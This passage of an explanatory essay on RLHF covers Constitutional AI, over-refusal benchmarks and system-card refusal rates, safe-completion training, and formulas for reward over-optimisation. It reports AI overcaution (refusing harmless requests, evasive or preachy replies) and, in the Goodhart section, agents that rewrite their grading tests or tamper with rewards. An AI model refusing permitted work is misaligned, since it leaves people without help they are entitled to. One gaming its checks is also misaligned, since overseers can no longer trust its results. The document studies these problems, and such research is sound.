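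They also considered many of the prompts "softball questions" and doubted that a real person would get much practical value from the conversations. A capable human assistant over chat would probably still have been much more useful than the model.

Some of the model's errors were also hard to spot. Its account of the origin of the word "gaol", for example, contained mistakes that most readers would miss without a reference book. Bai and colleagues conclude that human feedback stops penalising errors once they are subtle enough, so a win rate against writers is weak evidence of accuracy.

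### Constitutional AI

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, December 2022) introduced an Anthropic method aimed at reducing evasive answers. The method kept human labels for helpfulness but replaced those for harmlessness with an AI model's judgements, based on short written principles called a constitution. Each of the method's two phases used 16 principles.

The first phase is supervised:

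1. A helpful-only RLHF model answers a red-teaming prompt. In the paper's example, a user wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app.
2. The researchers draw a principle at random and ask the same model to criticise its answer accordingly. It points out that hacking someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal.
3. The model rewrites the answer. It now advises against the hacking and gives the reasons.
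4. The model repeats the critique and revision, producing four revisions for each prompt.
5. The researchers fine-tune a pretrained model on all the revisions, together with ordinary helpful answers.

The first revision usually removed most of the harm. The critiques were often inaccurate or exaggerated, and skipping them made no noticeable difference for large models. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues kept them because they may make the model's reasoning easier to inspect.

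The second phase is reinforcement learning from AI feedback. The fine-tuned model writes two responses to each red-teaming prompt. A separate feedback model then answers a multiple-choice question about which response better fits one principle, such as choosing what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The researchers trained a reward model on about 183,000 of these AI-labelled comparisons and about 135,000 human comparisons for helpfulness, then ran reinforcement learning as usual.

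An AI label can include a degree of confidence, which a worker's plain choice lacks. If the feedback model gives response A a probability q of being better, the label affects the loss as if a share q of a group of workers had preferred A. With q at 80%, the best-fitting gap between the scores is therefore 1.39 points. With q at 100%, no gap is large enough, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues got much better results from these soft labels than from all-or-nothing ones. When they had the feedback model reason step by step before choosing, nearly all its probabilities were close to 0% or 100%, so they limited q to between 40% and 60%. This caps the best-fitting gap at about 0.41 points. Without the limit, the policies learned to give more extreme responses.

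The constitutional models were almost never evasive. For example, when asked for the best career path for a woman, Anthropic's human-feedback model replied that it was unable to respond, while a constitutional model recommended any career she was passionate about. Crowdworkers also rated the constitutional models less harmful than equally helpful models trained on human feedback.

Those ratings don't show that AI labels are better than human ones. Crowdworkers in the new tests were told to prefer responses that gave an explanation over evasive ones when both were equally harmless. The workers who labeled the human-feedback model's training data had no such instruction and probably rewarded evasion. The constitutional models also started reinforcement learning from a model trained on the revised answers, while the human-feedback models started from a plain pretrained model. Human labels collected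 with better instructions might have fixed much of the same problem. The experiment does show that a policy can become less harmful without learning to refuse every sensitive question.

Over-optimisation also took a new form. Some over-trained constitutional models were too harsh with users, and some added stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies. When asked "Can you trust Asians?", one model objected to the stereotype at length and then, like earlier models, encouraged the user to seek therapy if they were struggling with such issues. The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage preachy or overreactive answers, which is much quicker than collecting tens of thousands of new labels and seemed to help.

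### Measuring over-refusal

Researchers now call it over-refusal when a model rejects harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", a routine programming question. Two benchmarks collect such prompts. According to *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026), XSTest has 250 handwritten safe prompts and OR-Bench has 80,000 prompts in ten categories.

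Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open-weight models, most of them fairly old by now, for over-refusal and for unsafe answers to harmful prompts. These are some of their OR-Bench results:

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
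| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Across all 21 models, the two rates had a correlation of about −0.03, so how often a model refused harmless prompts was almost no guide to how often it gave unsafe answers. Airavata did badly on both measures, and Qwen did well on both. The unsafe-answer rates are less certain than the refusal rates because the study's two AI judges disagreed much more about unsafe answers than about refusals.

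Particular words often seemed to trigger the refusals. Llama-3-8B refused a message from someone who was proud to be Jewish, on the grounds that its response might seem discriminatory. Adding context doesn't always reduce refusals. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* found that small models refused more often when the prompt invoked legal authority, though one might expect the opposite.

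Despite the near-zero correlation, a developer tuning one model may still have to trade some helpfulness for harmlessness, or the reverse. The correlation is across models from many developers, and a model that is good at recognising harmful requests can do well on both measures. Comparisons between models from a single developer are more informative about the trade-off, and Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, contain several.

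In 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.1 gave harmless responses to 98.76% of harmful requests, up from 97.27% for Opus 4. It refused 0.08% of benign requests, compared with 0.05% for Opus 4, a difference well within the margin of error. *Section 8*, an online summary of the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model refused 0.06% of benign requests, compared with 0.71% for Opus 4.6. But it also gave harmless responses to fewer harmful requests, 97.84% compared with 99.27%. Nearly all of that difference came from questions about illegal and controlled drugs.

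The same pattern appeared in cybersecurity, where Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. The two goals don't always conflict, though. For Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic reported high rates of harmless responses and one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model.

Anthropic's rates are not comparable with those in the table, because OR-Bench consists of prompts chosen to look dangerous. Anthropic has also changed its test categories, so its own figures are not strictly comparable over time.

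Refusal rates also don't measure how a model refuses. When GPT-4o refused without giving a reason, it used identical wording 72% of the time, according to *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026). Newer models varied their refusals more and gave reasons, which is closer to what Anthropic wanted in 2022.

### Training against over-refusal

One remedy is to penalise refusals directly. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026), the reward on a harmless prompt is the average of two scores. One comes from a reward model that favours helpful answers, and the other from GPT-5-mini, which judges whether the response is a refusal. The judge's instructions also describe a five-point scale of severity, from a direct answer to a response that moralises and refuses even safe related requests. This rewards the policy for answering, which Anthropic's red-teaming labels did not do, but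 the developer has to know in advance which prompts are harmless.

A user who asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display may be planning a Fourth of July show, doing a school project or building explosives. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to argue that training a model either to comply fully or to refuse outright works badly for such dual-use requests. A model can often answer them safely at a general level, although a detailed answer could help someone do harm.

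OpenAI's alternative, safe-completion training, judges the safety of the response instead of classifying the user's intent. The model should be as helpful as the safety policy allows, so it can explain a general principle and leave out dangerous details. OpenAI used this method for GPT-5 and reports that the reasoning version was safer, especially on dual-use prompts, than its earlier refusal-trained model, o3. It also reports that GPT-5 was substantially more helpful and that its remaining safety failures were less severe. The two models differ in many other ways, but OpenAI reports the same improvements in its own controlled experiments.

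A developer can also rely partly on a separate system to block dangerous requests. In 2022, Bai and colleagues tested a simple one that measured how far a request's internal representation in the model lay from those of ordinary helpfulness requests. Without any harmful examples to learn from, the best detector ranked a harmful request as more unusual than an ordinary one about 85% of the time. With ten harmful examples, this rose to about 94%.

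Systems separate from the policy can also block benign requests or let harmful ones through. In September 2026, Anthropic said the classifiers protecting Claude Fable 5.1 would continue to block some benign requests because the model's stronger cyber abilities called for a wider safety margin. These classifiers produced fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but were still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's.

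## How over-optimisation was measured and the formulas that fit it

Anthropic's early policies recommended therapy to mildly annoyed users because training had over-optimised them for harmlessness. Predicting how far training can go before quality starts to fall requires a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point, which Bai and colleagues supplied, and an inexpensive way to measure true quality, which Gao and colleagues found.

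### A straight line in d

In all their RLHF runs, Bai and colleagues saw the reward model's score rise roughly linearly with d for much of training, because the KL divergence grows with the square of a small change in the policy. In the two-answer moon example, moving a small share ε of the probability from B to A raises the average score by ε. It raises the KL divergence by only about 2ε², because the terms proportional to ε cancel, so the slope is about 0.71 points per unit of d.

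With any number of responses, the steepest possible slope near the start is √2 times the standard deviation of the starting model's scores. (In the example, each score is half a point from the average, so the standard deviation is 0.5.)

This reasoning only covers small changes. Because the line stayed roughly straight for so long, Bai and colleagues suggest that most of RLHF takes place within the range where the reasoning applies. They also conjecture that if policies of different sizes improve along parallel lines, a developer could measure the slope on a small policy and use it to predict how far a larger one will improve. Another conjecture is that training might make existing behaviours more common while the line is straight, and add new skills only after that. Their boldest guess is that the line is an upper bound on the reward at each distance.

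Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a version of this guess. They assume that the true rewards of the possible responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. No policy within K nats of the starting model can gain more than σ√(2K) on average. Plotted against d = √K, this bound is a straight line with the same slope as before, 1.41σ. At 8 nats, no method can gain more than four standard deviations on average. The proof relies on very high rewards being extremely rare, as they are in a normal distribution. If a few responses had enormous rewards, a policy could exceed the bound by finding them.

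A policy's reward-model score can rise without its quality improving. To check for this, Bai and colleagues split their static comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained policies against one reward model and compared its scores with the other's. The scores agreed closely until about 150,000 training samples, after which the reward model used in training gave higher scores. This test detects over-optimisation without new labels. But both reward models learned from the same kind of comparison, so they may share mistakes that the test can't detect.

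### A reward model in place of people

Human judges could catch some of those shared mistakes, but tracing a whole curve with them is expensive. Suppose labellers prefer a later version of a policy 52% of the time. With 1,000 comparisons, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, so the result could easily be chance. Reducing it to 0.5 points takes 10,000 comparisons. A curve with 20 points would then take 200,000, more than Anthropic's entire static dataset, and Gao and colleagues needed many curves. They therefore chose one large reward model as the judge and treated its score as the truth:

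1. As the judge, or gold reward model, they used the 6-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI had trained on human comparisons for InstructGPT.
2. They had a policy write pairs of responses, scored both with the gold model, and labelled the higher-scoring response as preferred. This produced 100,000 comparisons, 10% of which they held out for validation.
3. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the remaining 90,000. They also tried two smaller proxies but excluded them because their accuracy was close to chance.
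4. They optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either PPO with no KL penalty or best-of-n.
5. As optimisation continued, they measured both the proxy score and the gold score of the policy's responses.

Afterwards they put the scores on a common scale by shifting them so that the starting policy averaged zero and rescaling the gold scores to a standard deviation of 1. A gold reward of 0.5 is then an improvement of half a standard deviation over the starting policy's average. They also had to recalibrate the proxies. The labels recorded which response the gold model scored higher but not by how much, so training on them couldn't calibrate the proxies' confidence.

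Human labels are much noisier than the gold-model labels Gao and colleagues used, so a reward model trained on the same number of human comparisons would probably be less accurate than their proxies and easier to over-optimise. Aouad and colleagues repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, and in one version they drew each label at random from the Bradley-Terry probabilities, which changed 33.6% of the labels.

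### Two formulas and their peaks

As optimisation continued, the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. Gao and colleagues found that its curve had a different shape for each method:

best-of-n: R = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b ln d)

Here R is the gold reward, and a and b are coefficients fitted to the data. Gao and colleagues call them α and β, but their β is unrelated to the KL coefficient. Roughly, a larger a means faster improvement, and a larger b means improvement fades sooner. Both values depend on the method and on the reward model's size and training data.

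Quality peaks where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at

d* = a / (2b), with R* = a² / (4b)

For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b − b ln d, so the peak is at

d* = exp(a/b − 1), with R* = b d*

For example, suppose a = 0.6 for both methods, with b = 0.12 for best-of-n and b = 0.2 for reinforcement learning. With these invented coefficients, best-of-n peaks at d = 2.5 with a gold reward of 0.75, and reinforcement learning peaks at d = 7.4 with a gold reward of 1.48.

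| d | KL (nats) | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| 2.5 | 6.25 | 0.75 | 1.04 |
| 5 | 25 | 0 | 1.39 |
| 7.4 | 55 | below 0 | 1.48 |
| 10 | 100 | below 0 | 1.39 |
| 20 | 400 | below 0 | 0.02 |

Whatever the coefficients, going past the peak by the same factor loses a smaller share of the gain in reinforcement learning than in best-of-n. At twice the best distance, best-of-n has lost its entire gain over the starting policy, while reinforcement learning still has 61% of its peak gain. Reinforcement learning loses the rest at e (about 2.7) times the best distance. In terms of KL divergence, the gain falls to zero at 4 times the best value for best-of-n and about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning.

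Some later accounts get the reinforcement learning formula wrong. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of preference methods, gives it as a constant, plus a multiple of √KL, minus a multiple of KL. Because KL is d², this is the best-of-n formula. The correct formula has ln d in place of the second d in the best-of-n formula. For a run whose improvement peaks at 55 nats, the survey's version predicts that all improvement is lost at about 220 nats, while the correct one predicts about 400.

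### The prediction for 60,000 responses

Best-of-n leaves the model unchanged, but it still makes some responses more likely to reach the user, so it also has a KL divergence. Gao and colleagues calculate it with a standard formula:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling, log n − (n − 1)/n, comes from ranking every possible response by proxy score on a scale from 0 to 1. A single response from the starting model is equally likely to have any rank. The best of n responses has density n × uⁿ⁻¹ at rank u, so selection multiplies the probability of a response at that rank by the same factor. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the selected responses gives the KL divergence.

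| n | KL (nats) | d |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.80 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.35 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 |

Once n is large, each extra nat of KL divergence takes nearly three times as many responses. In the invented example, a developer would need about 1,400 responses per prompt to reach the peak and about 200 billion to lose the whole gain. Severe over-optimisation by best-of-n is therefore unlikely because it would take too many responses, though with a weaker reward model the peak could come at a much smaller n.

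Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000. They then ran an experiment with n up to 60,000, and the formula predicted the gold scores well. This is much stronger evidence than a good fit to existing data, because they couldn't have chosen the formula to suit the new results. But raising n from 1,000 to 60,000 only increases d from 2.4 to 3.2, so the test covers a fairly short stretch of the curve.

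Gao and colleagues made no such advance prediction for reinforcement learning. They fitted the formula to the low-KL part of their runs and checked how well it predicted the rest, but they had already used the full runs to choose the formula.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) later proved that the standard KL formula for best-of-n is an upper bound, and showed that it is not always exact using a case with two equally likely responses, as in the moon example. The best of 16 is then almost certain to be A, and the true KL divergence is about 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 1.8. As n increases, the true value never exceeds ln 2, but the formula's value keeps growing. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) also presents the formula as a bound and gives similar bounds for other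 measures of divergence.

The formula is nearly exact when the n responses are unlikely to include duplicates. Beirami and colleagues show that it is sufficient for n² times the probability of the most likely response to be far below 1. The error becomes large when n is high enough for the top-scoring response to appear many times. This is unlikely with long answers, which can be worded in many ways, but short answers repeat. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, one response to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" was just "A sponge". If the policy gives that answer once in a thousand attempts, it will appear about 60 times among 60,000.

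This correction does not affect the prediction for 60,000 responses. The KL formula depends only on n, so the fitted curve relates n to the gold reward, and its accuracy does not depend on the true KL divergence. The correction does matter when comparing best-of-n with reinforcement learning, because the true KL divergence for best-of-n can only be lower than the figures Gao and colleagues used.

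### Why quality eventually falls

The rise and fall is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four forms of the law, called regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Gao and colleagues use these forms to interpret the two coefficients.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise in the proxy. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the two have variances of 1 and 0.5. Picking responses with high proxy scores then partly means picking ones whose scores were raised by noise. If both follow normal distributions, the gold score accounts for 1/(1 + 0.5), or two-thirds, of any difference in the proxy score on average. A response that scores 3 points above average on the proxy has an expected gold score 2 points above average. The share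 is the same at every level, so this kind of noise slows the improvement but never reverses it. Gao and colleagues suggest that the gap between the slope of the proxy score and the coefficient *a* could measure the amount of regressional Goodhart.

In extremal Goodhart, the proxy tracks quality on ordinary responses but not on unusual ones. Among the starting model's answers to the moon prompt, the longer ones may well be better, because the very short ones leave out the landing. A reward model trained on these answers could learn that longer is always better, and PPO would then produce answers far longer than any in the comparisons. Gao and colleagues had seen this problem with length in other experiments. They expect extremal Goodhart to account for most of b, and therefore for most of the eventual fall in quality. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Reward Hacking in the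 Era of Large Models* that strong optimisation pushes the policy towards outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where the score depends mostly on superficial signs of quality.

Causal Goodhart arises when a feature accompanies quality without causing it. Informative answers tend to be both good and long, so a reward model can use length to predict quality, but padding an answer doesn't make it more informative. Gao and colleagues expect this to look much like regressional Goodhart in their experiments, so its effect would also appear in the coefficient *a*.

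In adversarial Goodhart, the policy manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues thought their models weren't capable of this, so neither coefficient covers it, and they warned that the formulas might break down for more capable models. That warning is more relevant now, because Wang and colleagues list cases in which AI agents rewrite the tests used to grade them or tamper with the reward. A smooth curve fitted to GPT-3 models is unlikely to predict when an agent will start doing this.

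These links between causes and coefficients are interpretations, because Gao and colleagues didn't vary the causes separately. They did prove that normally distributed noise can't make quality fall by itself. The fall they observed must therefore come from noise with some other distribution or from one of the other forms of Goodhart's law.

Later theory offers some support for a single peak. According to *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), under certain conditions the true reward in best-of-n can change direction at most once as n or the KL divergence grows. The true reward could also fall first and then rise, which the paper calls "reward grokking". The result doesn't explain why the best-of-n curve should be quadratic.

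### Why KL can't compare the two methods

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence from the starting model than best-of-n did, both to improve quality and to over-optimise. They attribute this to how the two methods search. Best-of-n always chooses among responses from the starting model, and its KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. Each PPO update builds on the previous one, and without a KL penalty the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

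A policy's KL divergence from the starting model can also increase without the policy getting better. Suppose the starting model begins half its answers with "Sure" and half with "Of course", and training happens to make it always choose "Sure". This adds 0.69 nats of KL without improving quality. Best-of-n avoids most of this waste because it selects responses only by their scores. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 16 responses scores 1.77 standard deviations above average, while Aouad and colleagues' upper bound for any method at the same KL divergence is 1.92. PPO can therefore score very little higher than best-of-n at the same KL.

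A PPO policy at a KL of 20 nats may therefore be less optimised than best-of-n at 10, and a KL limit that suits one method can be useless for the other. A limit of 10 nats could stop a PPO run early, but a developer using best-of-n would need 60,000 responses per prompt to reach it. KL still works well for measuring optimisation within one method, and Gao and colleagues found clean trends using it.

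PPO and best-of-n looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward. Early on, PPO needed a larger increase in proxy reward to reach the same gold reward as best-of-n, but its gold reward peaked higher. KL efficiency also differs from compute efficiency. A developer runs PPO once, during training, whereas best-of-n requires n responses every time a user asks a question.

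### The gold judge is also a model

The most serious objection to the design, which Gao and colleagues acknowledge, is that people may not like a response with a high gold score. The gold model may share some of the proxy's mistakes and so fail to penalise them. It also learned from labellers' choices, which may differ from what people actually want. Both problems could make real over-optimisation worse than the curves show.

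The riddle shows how the gold model can go wrong. These are some of the responses that a small proxy, with 12 million parameters, selected as n increased:

| n | Selected response | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A rambling answer about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | "A sponge" | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

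The usual answer is a sponge, but the gold model gives the pothole answer a higher score. The gold score also changes erratically from row to row. Gao and colleagues get smooth curves only by averaging over many prompts, so the curves can't be used to predict what will happen on a single prompt.

Stiennon and colleagues had already seen the same rise and fall in people's ratings of summaries, so it isn't just a product of using a model as the judge. The values of a and b might still be quite different with human judges.

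A more recent experiment suggests that policies can learn to score well with one particular gold judge. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter gold judge on pairs of Reddit stories, using readers' votes to decide which story was better. Its choices matched the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They then trained smaller judges on its labels. Some of these gave only a verdict, while others reasoned first. Finally, they trained story-writing policies on the smaller judges' verdicts.

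The gold judge usually preferred the policies trained by verdict-only judges. In the two settings that the researchers checked further, it rated these policies 135 and 269 Elo points higher, which implies win rates of about 69% and 82%. A different, much larger judge preferred them in only 17 of 40 comparisons in the first setting and 25 of 40 in the second. Raychev and colleagues call this check inconclusive, and the sample is small, but it suggests that much of the apparent advantage depended on which model was judging. In the first setting, 94% of the stories from the verdict-only policy at its peak began with the same line, which most readers would probably consider a fault.

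This experiment doesn't test the two formulas directly, because the policies learned through an online version of DPO instead of PPO and the researchers didn't fit a curve against KL. But it gives developers a reason to check results with a second judge from a different model family, or with people. Aouad and colleagues avoided part of the problem by using a gold model built on Llama and proxies built on Qwen. They used best-of-n and a method that reweights existing responses, so they didn't retest the formula for reinforcement learning either.

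### Problems with the fits

The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right at very small distances. Its slope becomes infinite as d approaches zero, because −ln d grows without limit, but Bai and colleagues' argument implies a finite initial slope. Gao and colleagues accept that their formula probably fails near zero.

They tried two alternatives that avoid the problem. Replacing ln d with ln(1 + d) gives a finite slope, but it made much worse predictions at larger distances. They also tried a power law:

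R = d(a − b dᶜ)

This adds a third coefficient, c, which was small in the best fits. When c is small, dᶜ is close to 1 + c ln d, so the power law is almost the same as the formula they chose. Setting c = 1 would give the best-of-n formula, so the small fitted value is good evidence that reinforcement learning follows a different curve. It is also another reason not to use the survey's version.

The infinite slope probably makes little practical difference. If gold scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the gain can't exceed 1.41d. With the invented coefficients, the formula exceeds this limit only when d is below 0.017, which is a KL divergence of about 0.0003 nats. Almost any useful amount of training goes far beyond that.

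Gao and colleagues couldn't find a good formula for the proxy score. In best-of-n, its plot against d is almost straight but curves enough that a straight line fits poorly. The formulas used for the gold score gave predictions that were too low at higher KL. For both methods, the proxy score seems to become roughly linear eventually, but Gao and colleagues left a better account of it to future work. The lack of a good formula also weakens their interpretation of the coefficient a, which assumes that the proxy score has a steady slope to compare it with.

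The experiments also cover a limited range of conditions. Gao and colleagues mostly used default PPO settings and say that other settings might produce different trends. Besides the InstructGPT prompts, they saw similar-looking curves with WebGPT, OpenAI's system for answering questions by browsing the web, but didn't report fits. Other researchers have since found the same rise and fall with DPO.

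The main difficulty for a developer is that a and b describe the gold score, which isn't available in an ordinary training run. The reward model's score is available at every step, but it keeps rising after quality has peaked, and no formula reliably converts it into the gold score. To find the peak of a real run, the developer still needs judgements from people or a separate model at several distances, and the coefficients from one reward model may not fit another.

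## How reward-model size, data and policy size change the result

A developer can spend what remains of an RLHF budget on a larger reward model, more comparisons or a larger policy. With only a few thousand comparisons, collecting more on new prompts is probably the best use of the money. With tens of thousands, each further comparison adds little, and a larger reward model seems to be better value, especially for a long training run. A larger policy usually makes a better assistant, but largely because it was better before RLHF began. Most of the evidence comes from experiments that used a model in place of human judges, so the direction of these effects is more reliable than their exact size.

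### A larger reward model moves the peak

Gao and colleagues varied the size of the proxy reward model while keeping the policy and the amount of data fixed. The coefficients in their two formulas changed roughly linearly with the logarithm of the proxy's size. Both a and b changed for best-of-n, but for reinforcement learning they could use the same a for every proxy, and only b changed, falling as the proxy grew.

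The reinforcement learning formula, R = d(a − b ln d), peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). If a stays fixed and b falls, quality peaks higher and at a larger d. The table uses invented coefficients, with a at 0.6 and b falling by 0.05 for every tenfold increase in the proxy's size.

| Proxy parameters | b | d at the peak | KL at the peak (nats) | Peak gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 0.30 | 2.7 | 7 | 0.82 |
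| 300 million | 0.25 | 4.1 | 16 | 1.01 |
| 3 billion | 0.20 | 7.4 | 55 | 1.48 |

The second tenfold increase raises the peak more than twice as much as the first, because b is inside an exponent. If the trend continued, four more tenfold increases would bring b to zero, and quality would then never fall however hard the developer optimised. The trend must therefore flatten somewhere. Gao and colleagues' largest proxy had only 3 billion parameters, so their fit is unreliable for the much larger reward models that developers use now.

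Reward-model size matters much less early in training. At a distance of 1, all three proxies in the table give a gold reward of 0.6. At 2.7, the smallest proxy peaks at 0.82, while the largest gives 1.09. At 7.4, the largest peaks and the smallest has lost its entire gain. A large reward model therefore adds little to a short training run. That may be why, in OpenAI's preliminary experiments for InstructGPT, policies trained with 6-billion-parameter reward models were as good as those trained with larger ones.

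Gao and colleagues interpret the fall in b as better robustness, meaning that a larger reward model makes fewer bad mistakes on responses unlike its training data. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which describes the training of reasoning models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, supports this with much larger reward models. The researchers trained four sizes of Qwen 2.5 as reward models on 82,000 preference pairs, some of them synthetic. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 92.0% at 7 billion parameters to 93.2% at 14 billion, 93.6% at 32 billion and 95.2% at 72 billion.

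A tenfold increase in reward-model size raised accuracy by only three points. Size mattered more during reinforcement learning, where the larger reward models handled unfamiliar responses from the policy better and kept training more stable. Style also had less influence on the rewards they gave. When the researchers corrected for style in their tests of the finished policies, scores fell more for the policies trained with small reward models. The researchers used no KL penalty, so nothing in the reward itself kept the policy close to the kinds of responses the reward model was trained on.

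*Does RLHF Scale?* reports smaller and less consistent gains. Its researchers trained a 9-billion-parameter policy with PPO against reward models of two sizes. These are the average scores on five benchmarks of maths, science, coding and general knowledge:

| Responses per prompt | Before RLHF | 9-billion reward model | 32-billion reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50.7 | 52.3 | 53.5 |
| 16 | 50.7 | 53.0 | 53.6 |

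The larger reward model added 1.2 points with four responses per prompt but only 0.6 with sixteen. On AlignBench, a test of general chat quality in Chinese, the smaller reward model produced the better policy. The researchers suspect that the larger one had overfitted to noise in the preference labels. That would fit the difference between tasks, since chat responses lack the definite labels that maths answers have.

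Using each reward model for best-of-n sampling produced considerably larger gains than PPO did. The reward models could evidently recognise better answers than PPO taught the policy to write. If so, the reinforcement learning stage loses some of the value of a larger reward model, and a developer with enough compute to sample several responses per request may get more of that value.

### The first few thousand comparisons

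A reward model needs enough data before its size can help. Gao and colleagues found that with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxy reward models of every size did little better than chance. Above that threshold, all of them improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. The threshold was about the same for every size. Gao and colleagues say this contradicts other results inside OpenAI and could be a quirk of their set-up.

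The proxies trained on little data may have had too few training updates. To check, Gao and colleagues trained some proxies for four epochs on 2,000 comparisons and others for one epoch on 8,000, which gave both groups the same number of updates. A reward model that scores both responses equally has a loss of ln 2, or 0.693.

| Training data | Validation loss | Improvement on chance |
|---|---|---|
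| 2,000 comparisons, one epoch | 0.686 | 0.007 |
| 2,000 comparisons, four epochs | 0.684 | 0.009 |
| 8,000 comparisons, one epoch | 0.655 | 0.038 |

Training repeatedly on the same comparisons barely changed the loss and did not change the gold reward after optimisation. Using four times as many comparisons improved both substantially. A developer with 2,000 comparisons can't make up for having too few labels by using more computation.

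The figure of 2,000 applies to a general assistant, and narrower tasks can need less. For example, Christiano and colleagues used 900 comparisons to train a backflip.

Once past the threshold, a developer can improve the reward model by adding parameters or data. Gao and colleagues hypothesised that two reward models with the same validation loss would withstand optimisation equally well, whatever their size and training data. Their best-of-1,000 results weakly supported this. If the hypothesis is right, the developer should choose whichever way of lowering the loss costs less. By Bai and colleagues' accuracy formula, doubling the data raises accuracy about as much as quadrupling the model's size.

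The choice of comparisons matters as well as the number. *Does RLHF Scale?* trained reward models on labelled solutions to up to 11,000 maths questions. A total of about 55,000 solutions could come from five solutions to every question or forty solutions to each of an eighth of the questions. For the same total, covering more questions consistently gave a better reward model, and the advantage grew when the reward model had more answers to choose from. Labellers who have already judged several responses to the moon prompt should therefore probably move on to a different prompt.

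### A law for comparisons and KL

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. The coefficients a and b changed with the number of comparisons, but much less regularly than with the proxy's size. In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues proposed a law to fill the gap. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget in nats, the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

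√min(ln M, K)

The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. A small KL budget keeps the policy from moving far enough to use all the information in the comparisons. If the budget is large but there are few comparisons, the policy can move a long way, but the comparisons contain too little information to determine which direction it should move in.

As well as independent, normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation σ, their theory assumes that only a fraction p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. This gives a second upper bound, on data, alongside the earlier one on KL:

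gain ≤ σ√(2K)

gain ≤ σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM))

The proof of the KL bound uses a standard inequality that limits how much a policy can raise the average of any quantity without moving more than K nats. Applied to the reward, it gives, for every positive number t,

gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The first term reflects the KL budget, and the second reflects how rarely the starting model writes responses with very high rewards. The bound holds for every t, so we can choose the value that makes the right-hand side smallest, t = √(2K)/σ. The two terms then add up to σ√(2K).

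The second bound comes from counting. M comparisons can involve at most 2M different responses. The comparisons contain no information about any other response, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. At best, the policy picks the best of the relevant responses that labellers saw, of which there are about 2pM. The highest of N draws from a normal distribution is, on average, no more than σ√(2 ln N) above the mean. This limit grows very slowly with N. For σ = 1, it is 3.7 with a thousand draws and 5.3 with a million.

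Aouad and colleagues also prove that a well-chosen dataset can come close to these limits. With about 5,000 comparisons, a developer could compare every pair among 100 responses and rank them completely. The policy can then pick the highest-ranked response that suits the prompt. With M comparisons, this method covers only about √(2M) responses instead of 2M, but the difference has little effect because the limit depends on the logarithm of that number. For large datasets, the result is within a factor of about 1.4 of the upper bound. If labels are noisy, ranking responses by their share of wins works nearly as well once there are enough responses.

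One weakness of the counting argument as a description of RLHF is that it assumes a comparison gives the policy no information about a slightly reworded version of the same answer. Reward models are meant to score responses that no labeller has seen, and they can do so because similar responses tend to have similar quality. The fraction p allows for some overlap between prompts, but it only roughly approximates what a neural network learns, so the case for the law depends mostly on the experiments.

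### How well the law fits

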